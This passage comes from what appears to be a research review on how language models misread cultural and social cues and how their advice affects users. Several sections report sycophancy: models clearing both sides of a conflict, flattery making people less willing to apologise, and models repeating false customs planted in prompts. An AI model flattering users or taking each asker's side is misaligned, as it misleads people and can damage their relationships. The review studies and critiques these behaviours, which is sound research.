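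The measurement does not show that the models would make this mistake. They had to choose the conventional form and answer with only one letter, so a model could accept both pronouns and still put all its probability on the more usual one. Asking separately whether each pronoun is acceptable would test this more directly.

### Asking from both sides

When a model excuses a user whom other people blame, it may be taking the user's side or applying a different standard of good behaviour. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by presenting each conflict from both sides. They took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer not at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each post from the other person's point of view. Models had to give a one-word verdict on each version. A model applying any consistent standard should not clear both people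 when one has wronged the other.

On average, the 11 models cleared both people in 48% of the pairs. GPT-5 did so in 22%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash in 15%.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test in May 2026 with 1,000 pairs and newer models. They tested the models through both the consumer apps and the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers and most researchers use. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother describes "a much-needed night with my coworkers". The table shows how often each model cleared both sides.

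| Model | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43% | 82% |

Three of the models took the user's side about twice as often in the app as through the API, while DeepSeek did so about half as often. The study could not identify the cause, but one possibility is the extra instructions that companies often give their apps. API scores may therefore be a poor guide to what ordinary users see. This matters because *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that one-sided affirmation made people more certain they were right and less willing to repair a conflict.

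The rewritten accounts are a weak point of this method. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Alexis Wang, 2026) found that 52% of them had lost important details, and that using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. If the rewriting leaves out an insult, the person who gave it may look blameless, and a model that clears both sides has judged each account reasonably. The model also can't say that the situation is unclear or that both people are partly to blame, because it has to give a one-word verdict.

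### A check for unclear cases

The same method works for ambiguous situations if the test allows full replies. The tester needs cases with two defensible readings and a question that both people could ask. For example, Lena tells Omar after a meeting, "I could take a look at the slides", and he says, "Great." Lena may have offered to comment on the slides or to finish them. On the day of the presentation, they are unfinished. Lena and Omar separately ask the model who was supposed to finish them.

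| What the model tells Lena | What the model tells Omar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| You only offered comments | She agreed to finish them | Fails: takes each user's side |
| You only offered comments | She only offered comments | Fails: consistent, but treats one reading as settled |
| Misunderstandings happen | Misunderstandings happen | Fails: names neither reading |
| It could mean either; check the meeting notes and who had the file | The same | Passes |

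A test that only checks for side-taking would miss the second failure. To pass, the model should name both readings in both replies and say what would decide between them. It may say that one reading is more likely if it gives a reason, and it may recommend a step that makes sense either way, such as dividing up the remaining slides now. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes a similar format for unclear requests, in which the model gives several answers and states the interpretation behind each. The user then doesn't have to answer a clarifying question first.

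The test also needs clear cases, such as one in which Lena wrote, "I'll finish the slides by Tuesday." Otherwise a model could pass by calling everything unclear. The correction used for *taarof*, which adds the two pass rates and subtracts 100, would give such a model at most zero.

A person should write or check both accounts to make sure they contain the same facts, and two people should mark the replies independently. Their raw agreement can be misleading when most replies fail, because the markers would often agree by chance. If each marker failed 87.5% of the replies at random, they would agree on about 78% of them. An actual agreement of 85% would then score only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

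## Finding out why a model misreads

When a model tells a visitor to Iran to accept a taxi driver's offer of a free ride, thank him and get out, the mistake could have several causes. The model may never have learned about the ritual of *taarof*. It may explain *taarof* well when asked, yet not connect it with the taxi. It may recognise the ritual but still write a poor reply. Or the very common pattern of accepting a kind offer with thanks may outweigh the cue that the ride is in Iran. Training the model on more text about Iran would help in the first case but might do little in the others.

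Researchers can look for the cause by changing one thing and asking again.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge is missing | Ask about the rule directly, in several languages | The answer stays wrong |
| The prompt does not bring the knowledge out | Add a cue that does not contain the answer, such as the local language | The answer becomes right |
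| The model converts its knowledge poorly into an answer | Keep the situation and change the answer format | The answer changes with the format |
| A typical pattern outweighs the cues | Keep the pattern and change the cue that should decide the matter | The answer stays the same |

### Asking in another language

Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated their *taarof* scenes into Persian and gave them to the same five models. On scenes that call for the ritual, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. The gains were 33 points for GPT-4o, 25 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 13 for Llama 3 and 11 for Dorna. Translating a scene adds no explanation of the ritual, so DeepSeek V3 must already have learned much of what it needed. These figures leave out the scenes that call for a plain answer, so some of the gain may come from models giving ritual replies more often in Persian, whatever the scene.

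The researchers also showed Llama 3 twelve worked examples, which raised its score on such scenes from 37.2% to 57.6%. They take this as another sign of hidden knowledge, but it is weaker evidence than the translation because the model could have learned the rules from the examples. It could have learned the rule for compliments, for instance, from an example in which someone plays one down.

*Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) suggests that the local language might help because people write about a culture's customs most fully in its main language. But the benefit was much smaller when Eriksson and colleagues used local languages for 30 everyday scenarios in 16 societies, including Iran. The models' average error within a society fell by 0.02 to 0.11 on a scale with a range of five points, and their correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12.

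The local languages also made the societies look less alike, but this was not always an improvement. Claude Opus 4.6's compression ratio doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, while its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. A model may use the rating scale differently in each language, which would push societies apart even if the local language added no information about them. Eriksson and colleagues therefore asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four of their languages. GPT-5.4's ratings of these societies were about twice as spread out as in English when the questions about each society were in its own language, but no more spread out than in English when the questions about all four were in the same other language. The extra spread did not clearly follow the surveyed differences better for any of the four models.

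Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a cleaner comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Eriksson and colleagues calculated how much of the difference between the two countries' survey answers each model reproduced, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. The results ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic, so no model reproduced much of the difference in either language.

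The two studies' results probably differ because they test different kinds of knowledge. Persian is tied to one tradition of politeness, in which an offer often has a conventional reply that a model can learn from text. A question in Arabic could be about Algiers or Riyadh, and few people have written down how the two cities' norms differ on arguing in a library. The *taarof* result is therefore consistent with models having knowledge that English prompts did not bring out, while the Arabic result looks more like missing knowledge.

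Eriksson and colleagues say that their results could also come from poor prompts or trouble turning knowledge into numbers. They partly tested the second explanation by asking a more direct question and using a scale from 0 to 100. All four models still made societies look too alike, and their correlations stayed between 0.21 and 0.33, so the rating format is unlikely to be the main cause.

A question in Hindi also hints that the user is Indian, so a test has to separate language from country. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, did this with ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Each prompt named the user's country and was written in either English or the local language. Two other models rated how individualist the advice was, from 1 to 5. Using the local language instead of English made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice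 0.14 points less individualist and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice became 0.09 points more individualist, which could be chance. This shift is too close to Gemini's to support the paper's conclusion that GPT-5.4, unlike Gemini, responds only to the stated country.

The same study found that all three models gave Japanese users more group-oriented advice than Japanese survey answers would suggest, which it attributes to an outdated stereotype. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is rough. For example, the study compares advice about arranged marriage with attitudes to divorce.

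### Leaving out the country

Gohari Sadr and colleagues also removed the words "in Iran" from their English scenes. Llama 3's score fell by 11.7 points and Dorna's by 4.5, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 scored about the same, so naming the country had barely helped them. DeepSeek V3 used knowledge when the scenes were in Persian that it hardly used when English scenes named Iran.

When a prompt names no country, a model still has to assume some set of norms. Eriksson and colleagues had each model rate their 150 scenarios without naming a society, then compared the answers with the model's estimates for 90 named societies. The closest match was the United States for three models and Australia for Claude Opus 4.6, with the United States a close second. But when they compared the same answers with real survey ratings, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness.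 The models' default answers were closer to their own estimates of American norms than to the norms Americans reported.

Other studies also find an American or English-speaking default. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a questionnaire about values. Most models' answers were closest to those of the United States when the prompt named no culture. Naming a culture moved seven of the eight closer to it, although the models had trouble with Japan and China.

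Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, measured which countries' customs models default to in written advice. Their test, CultureLens, has 9,261 situations from 75 countries and takes its norms from the Cultural Atlas, the guide also used to build NormAd. When the prompt named no country, advice from three open models matched the local custom 22 to 26 points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the rest. Naming the country cut this gap to between 7 and 9 points. Many of the wrong answers therefore occurred because the prompt didn't name the country, which a user could do in two words.

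### Turning thinking mode on

If a model has the knowledge but does not combine the cues, writing out its reasoning before answering might help. Kim and colleagues tested this on the film dialogues in SCRIPTS. They ran two models with thinking mode off and on, and compared GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI model that always reasons first. The table shows the percentage of answers that were highly likely and the percentage that were unlikely, without and with thinking.

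| Model | English, highly likely | English, unlikely | Korean, highly likely | Korean, unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 76.7 → 80.7 | 11.6 → 8.6 | 64.2 → 74.2 | 21.5 → 15.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.9 → 77.6 | 15.4 → 13.8 | 58.2 → 53.8 | 31.8 → 23.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.3 → 67.3 | 16.4 → 10.7 | 45.5 → 46.7 | 44.4 → 44.3 |

Kim and colleagues report that none of these differences is statistically significant. This is surprising for o3's ten-point lead over GPT-4o in Korean, since chance would rarely produce a gap that large over 567 dialogues. Even if the lead is real, it may not come from reasoning, because the two models differ in other ways too. In Korean, thinking mode made Gemini name fewer unlikely relationships and fewer highly likely ones, so more of its answers fell in between. Longer reasoning cannot do much to help a model that misunderstands a Korean kinship word.

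### Supplying the age, gender and relational dimensions

A model might also fail because it misjudges how close, equal or formal two speakers are. Kim and colleagues tested this by giving four models the annotators' labels for these dimensions. In a separate condition, each model inferred the labels itself before answering. The table shows the change in each model's share of highly likely answers, in percentage points.

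| Model | English, annotators' labels | English, model's own labels | Korean, annotators' labels | Korean, model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −9.8 | −13.4 | +3.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −15.6 | −11.9 | +8.0 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −15.8 | −2.4 | −7.4 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.2 | +1.0 | −2.7 | −9.3 |

Even the annotators' labels lowered all four scores in English. They reduced unlikely answers for every model except Qwen3-8B, so they helped more with ruling out bad answers than with finding the best one. Similarly, the annotators' age and gender labels cut GPT-4o's share of unlikely answers in English by 4.8 points, but also cut its share of highly likely answers by 4.1 points.

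The models seem to have matched the labels to textbook relationships. When a label indicated no hierarchy, the most common change was from "parent and child" to "friends". GPT-4o also misread a friendly superior and subordinate because of their intimate tone, even though they used clear terms of address. Here the models favored a typical pattern over the cues, and more information about closeness or rank strengthened this tendency.

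The labels that models inferred were often wrong. GPT-4o was right about age 49% of the time, gender 58%, intimacy 63%, hierarchy 72% and formality 74%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on intimacy (78%) but was right about gender only 41% of the time. Some errors were unavoidable, because a short dialogue without names may not reveal a speaker's gender. Still, GPT-4o's share of highly likely answers in English fell by 15 points when it used its own guesses about age and gender. Telling a model to work out such details first can therefore add mistakes.

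### Knowing a custom and noticing that it matters

Wu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *SocialCC*, tried to separate knowledge from its use with 3,060 handwritten scenarios involving people from 60 countries. Two models play the characters, and one of them steers the conversation towards a cultural mistake. In one scenario, Jim and Sasha are planning work with Mary, a Dutch colleague. The conversation has three steps:

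1. Jim suggests working on 27 April, which is King's Day in the Netherlands. The test is whether the model playing Sasha objects without a hint.
2. Jim asks whether the date might be a problem, which tests whether the model knows about the holiday.
3. Jim proposes something that conflicts with a widely held value, in this case the importance of leisure to Dutch people. Sasha's model scores 3 if it reaches its goal and respects that value, 2 if it respects the value but gives up the goal, 1 if it reaches the goal at Mary's expense, and 0 if it does neither.

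| Model | Noticed the problem | Knew the custom | Knew the value | Behaviour (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 58% | 45% | 2.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 53% | 41% | 2.04 |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 61% | 31% | 1.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37% | 50% | 37% | 1.96 |

GPT-4o had the most knowledge of customs but often did not mention them unprompted. Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, flagged more problems than it could explain. Wu and colleagues suggest that models sometimes apply knowledge from another culture. For example, a model may reject chrysanthemums as a gift for a Dutch patient because they are linked with death in China, and so reach the right answer by luck.

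But every scenario contains a conflict, so a model that objects to most suggestions would also score well on noticing. The behaviour score doesn't show whether a model acted on the custom it knew, because the third step is about a different fact.

*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests each taboo with both a direct question and an ordinary request that hides the taboo. One direct question is whether a green hat is a suitable gift for a Chinese man, for whom it implies that his wife is unfaithful. In English, GPT-4o mini recognised but broke 68% of the taboos, and recognised and respected 27%. Qwen3-8B recognised but broke 63%.

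These figures probably overstate what the models knew. By these figures, GPT-4o mini recognised about 95% of the taboos, but it answered only 76% of the direct questions correctly, and guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right. Even so, a model that knew three quarters of the taboos and applied that knowledge would have broken far fewer than 71% of them. Thinking mode helped a little, lowering Qwen3-8B's violation rate in English from 76% to 69%.

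Unexpectedly, several models, including GPT-4o mini, broke taboos more often when the language of the question came from a culture close to the culture in question. Such a language may bring out more knowledge of the culture, as Persian did for *taarof*, without making a model more careful.

### CultureLens and false claims about a custom

Arif and colleagues compared choosing the right behaviour with producing it. When the prompt named the country, their three models picked the right one of two options 76% to 87% of the time, but only 58% to 75% of their free-text advice matched the custom. The researchers conclude that multiple-choice tests overstate how well models behave. Guessing could account for nearly all of this gap, though. If a model knows a share k of the customs and guesses the rest, its expected score with two options is

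k + (1 − k) / 2

If k is set to each model's free-text score, the predicted scores are 79% for Llama 3.1 8B, 82% for Gemma 3 12B and 87% for Qwen 3.5 27B. The actual scores were 76%, 84% and 87%, so there is little reason to think the models have learned customs that they cannot describe.

A second experiment gives better evidence that a model can fail to apply a custom it has learned. In one situation, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, which the host should put aside to open later. When the prompt falsely stated that people there open gifts at once, models usually answered as if this were true. With false statements like this in the prompt, Llama still answered correctly in only 26% of cases, Gemma in 24% and Qwen in 52%, counting only customs that each model had described correctly when given just the country's name.

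Arif and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity, using a mechanism called attention that lets each word draw on earlier ones. They blocked attention to the false statement while the model wrote its answer. On customs the model knew, correct answers rose from 26% to 89% for Llama and from 18% to 86% for Gemma in the sample used for this test. On customs the model did not know, correct answers reached only 14% for Llama and 26% for Gemma.

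This recovery is not surprising, because blocking the statement everywhere is almost the same as deleting it from the prompt. The more informative result is that blocking it in only four of Llama's 32 layers, or six of Gemma's 48, restored most of the correct answers. True and false statements took effect at the same depth, which suggests that the models did little to check them against what they had learned about the country.

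How the prompt presented the false claim made a large difference. The table shows the percentage of answers that still matched the real custom.

| Presentation of the false claim | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a guide to local customs | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Stated without a source | 18.0 | 15.2 | 48.0 |
| As hearsay | 30.5 | 45.0 | 86.0 |
| Followed by the user's doubt | 43.2 | 59.5 | 91.0 |

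The user's doubt adds no facts about Indonesia, so it may have led the model to use knowledge it already had. But a model could also get the right answer by reversing any claim the user doubts. Researchers would need to add the same doubt to true claims to tell these explanations apart. All three models are fairly small, and larger ones may more often give correct answers despite false claims.

### Social commonsense and the reasons a model gives

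The models in these experiments often had relevant knowledge but depended on the prompt to bring it out, whereas an Iranian passenger does not need a reminder that *taarof* exists. A confident false claim could also displace that knowledge. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model has never learned a custom, and a correct answer to a direct question is equally weak evidence that the model will follow the custom when a user asks for help with a gift.

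A model's explanation can mislead readers about why it misread a cue. In the CultureLens experiment, Llama repeated the false custom from the prompt as a fact in 75% of its answers, and Gemma did so in 85%. Both models had often described the real custom correctly when the prompt left out the false claim, but someone reading only these answers would conclude that they had never learned it.

Much of the outcome was also settled before the explanation began. A simple statistical program could use a model's internal activity just before the first word of its answer to predict whether the model would resist the false claim. The program scored 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.92 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same caution applies to the step-by-step reasoning that Kim and colleagues used to explain errors in SCRIPTS.

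A model's stated reason is still useful as a hypothesis to test. When a female coworker in one of the *taarof* scenes offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined, saying that sharing food was not appropriate, "especially given our genders". A researcher can make the coworker a man, leave everything else unchanged and run both versions several times. If GPT-4o declines the man's lunch just as often, the coworker's gender probably did not cause the refusal.

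## Checking the effects on people who use assistants and search

Gemini 2.5 Flash mistook a shop clerk and a customer for mother and child, and then approved of sharing a home address. Both people were film characters, so the advice harmed nobody. A misreading can do harm only if a user believes the reply or sends it to someone, and often that other person also has to react. Most tests examine only the reply. The table shows how far the main studies have traced the effects of four kinds of mistake.

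| Mistake | Seen in model output | Effect on the user | Effect on the other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reply in a group chat | Yes | Inferred | Inferred |
| Message drafted in the wrong register | Yes | Measured | Inferred |
| One-sided advice about a conflict | Yes | Measured | Inferred |
| Search answer for the wrong country | Indirectly | Inferred | Inferred |

*SCENE*, for example, counted how often models broke a group's norm. Those counts do not show whether real members would have left the group, complained or laughed.

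### How many people ask for advice

Surveys suggest that many young people ask chatbots for personal advice, but the figures depend heavily on the question. The Pew Research Center found that 12% of US teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional support or guidance, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* cites a survey in which nearly a third of US teenagers said they had "serious conversations" with AI instead of with people, and another in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. The second survey is *Singles in America*, from the dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute, so its figure may not apply to young people who are married.

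None of these figures comes from the AI companies' own records, and none measures how often people ask what a message meant or how to address someone. A teenager who asked for advice once may count the same as one who asks every night.

### Advice about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* provides the best evidence that one-sided advice affects users. Its journal version, published in March 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict described on a Reddit forum, where members had blamed the writer. They then read a reply that either approved of the writer's behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past for eight turns with a model that the researchers had set up to approve or disapprove. The approving model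 endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after flattery than after criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | In the right | Willing to repair |
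|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 (−28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 (−21%) |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 (−10%) |

For a real conflict, the effect on repair was about a third as large as in the first experiment, perhaps because people already have firm views about their own conflicts. Neither the reply's tone nor its label clearly affected these two ratings. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but flattery influenced them just as much.

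Participants also wrote letters to the other person. After critical replies, 75% of the letters included an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after flattering replies. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone made up afterwards.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering model with a neutral one in a further experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, those who had talked to the flattering model did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame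 and perspective-taking are different from willingness to apologise, so both results can be right, but the second is a reason not to attribute the whole 10% to flattery.

Being less willing to apologise is not always a mistake either. In the imagined conflicts, forum members agreed that the writer was at fault, but for the live chats the researchers looked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had little to apologise for. Flattery made participants more certain without giving them better evidence, which is the same problem as interpretive closure. Flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

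Users do not seem to penalise flattery. Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and some described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled models, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. High user ratings are therefore weak evidence that a model has read a conflict correctly.

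### Days and weeks of advice

People often return to an assistant with their problems, so Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 Americans. Three of the four groups discussed personal topics every other day, each with one of three models (flattering, neutral or challenging). At the end, the group with the flattering model was slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the group with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

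That gap is small but worth following up. It corresponds to a Cohen's d of 0.20, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). At that size, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the flattering group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The researchers had registered satisfaction in advance only as an exploratory measure, and they found no drop in the time people spent with others.

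A separate experiment with 592 people suggests how it might arise. After one conversation with the flattering model, participants expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). People may find a friend who asks awkward questions less appealing than a model that never does.

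In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship topics with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants became slightly more willing to take the model's advice each day, whether or not it had personal information about them. They also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, except in one of the three groups, where the model used participants' answers to an earlier survey. Every group talked to an AI, so the study cannot show how much comfort would have changed without one.

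Feeling ready to take advice is different from acting on it. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following AI advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. But in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a real-money donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbot as more convincing and trustworthy than the human adviser, yet donations did not differ between the three groups. Human advice did not change donations either, so the result may mean that donations are hard to influence rather than that AI advice is harmless.

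### Help for people who are unsure

The same habit of consulting a model can help someone who does not know how to begin a difficult conversation. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) reports interviews with people who used AI to plan messages and handle conflicts. About half said it had little or no effect on their relationships, and about half said it helped. One man used it as a tutor while approaching a woman he liked. A woman said it made her "less harsh", even if the relationship did not change much.

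The model suggested to another participant that his parents had acted as they did because they knew he was sensitive and feared that grief would overwhelm him, which he had not considered. An explanation like this can make a son less angry. It could also be wrong, since the model had only his account, but a charitable guess that leads him to talk to his parents does less damage than a guess that leads him to avoid them. Interviews cannot show whether the relationships improved, and the parents might have described the change differently.

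People can also practise before the real conversation. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), participants tried to support three partners, each played by a language model. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive no feedback, two short videos by a human coach, personal feedback from an AI coach, or both the videos and the AI feedback. Because of the random assignment, this experiment gives stronger evidence than the interviews do that practice and coaching can help. However, a model playing someone in distress may react less harshly to mistakes than a real friend would, so the benefit in real conversations is still partly inferred.

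### Emails in someone else's style

An assistant that drafts a user's messages can affect a relationship even if the user never asks for advice. For *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Sakai, Shoda and colleagues had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a boss in their own language, to ask a favour, disagree with a decision or refuse a task. Participants wrote the first email without AI. For each of the other two, they could edit an AI draft, one direct and one deferential. The deferential draft requesting leave contained repeated apologies and the phrase "this selfish request".

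The researchers counted markers of indirectness and deference, such as apologies and polite request forms. They call the deferential style high-context. Japanese participants used more of these markers when writing alone. The table shows how the number of markers per 100 words changed with each draft, and how much of the final email came from the draft.

| Writers | Direct draft: change | Direct draft: share kept | Deferential draft: change | Deferential draft: share kept |
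|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | 87% | +0.23 | 90% |
| American | −0.53 | 95% | +4.90 | 94% |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that a draft has a stronger influence when its style is unfamiliar. A simpler explanation is that people sent both drafts almost unchanged. Suppose a Japanese writer normally uses eight markers per 100 words, an American uses three, and the draft contains eight. If both send it unchanged, the American's count rises by five and the Japanese writer's stays the same, even though the draft influenced both equally. Japanese writers in fact kept slightly less of the direct draft, whose style was less familiar to them, than of the deferential one.

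The high share of kept text matters more for judging misreadings, because many users may not correct a model that chooses the wrong register. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the boss was imaginary and the researchers picked the drafts that differed most in style. They also left out people who had not requested both drafts, including 36% of the eligible Americans. One of these said, "I don't trust AI in cases that touch on very intricate matters."

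Japanese users may also get a more suitable draft in ordinary use, because all three models that wrote drafts for the study were more deferential when prompted in Japanese than in English. No boss read the emails, so the study cannot show whether the direct ones would have caused offence in Japan or the apologetic ones would have seemed odd in America.

Shorter suggestions have an effect too. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to email a boss asking for two weeks' leave. About half of them saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The suggestions cut the average time per task by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans.

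They also made the two groups' writing more alike. The average similarity in meaning between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (d = 0.44), on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Some increase was inevitable, because the same model had written roughly half of each text. To find out which group had moved, the researchers compared writers who used AI with writers from the other country who did not. Indians with AI moved towards the Americans' natural style (d = 0.22) more than Americans with AI moved towards the Indians' (d = 0.12). Both effects are small, and the researchers' significance tests overstate how certain the effects are because each text appears in dozens of comparisons.

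The emails to the boss changed in ways that are harder to notice than a reference to food. A simple program could tell Indian from American emails 82.9% of the time when they were written without AI, but only 60% of the time when they were written with it. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for about 55% of the AI-assisted emails, so the program did only slightly better than that. This shows that a national difference in style nearly disappeared, but it doesn't show that the emails became ruder or less effective.

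### Asking a model to answer as a native speaker

Someone who wants advice suited to another culture may ask an assistant to answer as a native speaker would. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (August 2026), Won and Hu tested whether this gives the same advice as asking in that culture's language. They put 600 English questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an advice forum to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each of 12 other languages, the models either answered a translated question in that language or answered the English question in English as a "native speaker".

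In a separate task, the models had to choose between confronting the problem, withdrawing from it, and taking a less direct approach such as mediation or compromise.

| Method | Confront | Less direct approach | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no persona | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| English, native-speaker persona | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| The other language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |

On average, the persona moved the choices only about a third of the way from the English answers to those in the other language. In written advice, persona answers used more friendly and positive words but gave less concrete help with planning what to do. In one example, a woman's boyfriend always responds to criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean answer suggested she tell him she hoped he would not hear her words as an attack. When it answered in English as a native Korean speaker, it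 suggested she tell him, "I'm asking you to take responsibility."

This does not show that the Korean answer is closer to what Koreans would advise, because Won and Hu did not ask any native speakers and the questions came from an English-language forum. The difference in confrontation is only 3.5 percentage points, so most users would get the same broad recommendation either way. Still, a user who asks in English for a Korean point of view may get a different answer than a Korean friend would get by asking in Korean.

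### Manners between people and manners towards the user

*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, January 2026) separates norms between people from norms between a person and an AI. The first kind covers what the user should do, such as greeting the eldest person in a Singaporean household politely. The second covers how the model should treat its user. A model can give good advice about a host's grandmother while addressing the user too familiarly. Some norms belong to both groups. In Canada, neither a dinner guest nor an assistant should start asking about someone's wealth. Others, such as a rule about tipping waiters, apply only between people.

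To show the distinction, the researchers generated prompts from the norms in NormAd and named the country in half of them. A language model judged whether each reply broke a relevant norm. The table shows how often it found a violation.

| Model | Between people, no country | Between people, country named | Towards the user, no country | Towards the user, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
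| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Only Gemini clearly improved when the country was named, and only on norms between people. That makes sense, because "in France" indicates which table manners to recommend but not necessarily that the user is French. But the models are old, and no human experts checked the judge's decisions, so the percentages are best read as an illustration.

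Another weakness of the figures for treatment of the user is that NormAd's rules describe how people treat each other, and users may want something different from a machine. The researchers note that people may expect an AI to be more deferential than another person would be, or may not expect it to return favours. Researchers would have to ask Egyptian users to find out whether they consider a reply rude.

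### Search queries that leave out the country

Suppose someone in Leeds is planning a trip to Tehran and types "taxi driver refuses money what to do". The query does not name Iran or say whether the driver is a stranger or a friend's cousin. A search service may guess the country from the device's location, the language or earlier searches, and here the location and language suggest England. If a language model writes the answer, it may fill any remaining gaps with whatever is most common in its training text. The query "what to call mother-in-law" leaves out even more, including the family's religion and how well the two people know each other.

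In Agarwal and colleagues' writing experiment, the program gave GPT-4o the topic but not the writer's country. The first food it suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The suggestions adapted once a writer typed something that pointed to India. The first suggestions seem to have changed few writers' answers. Among the Indian writers, 5 of 36 with AI wrote about Christmas, compared with 3 of 24 without it.

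Those writers knew their own favourite festival, so they could ignore a bad guess. The traveller from Leeds cannot do the same, because he is searching for a custom he does not know. An English answer about generous drivers would look reasonable to him.

Searching the web could prevent the mistake if the service finds a page about Iran. It could also cause a mistake, because the models in the CultureLens experiment nearly always accepted a false claim that appeared to come from a guide to local customs. Both possibilities are inferences from other kinds of tests.

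There is little direct evidence about search. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites audits of AI search that cover baby care and pregnancy, bias, and whether users can verify an answer from its sources, but none about etiquette or travel. A useful audit would send the same short question from several countries, with and without naming the destination, and record whether each answer names the country it describes. It would then ask people who read the answer what they planned to do.

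### Scores from the API and answers in the app

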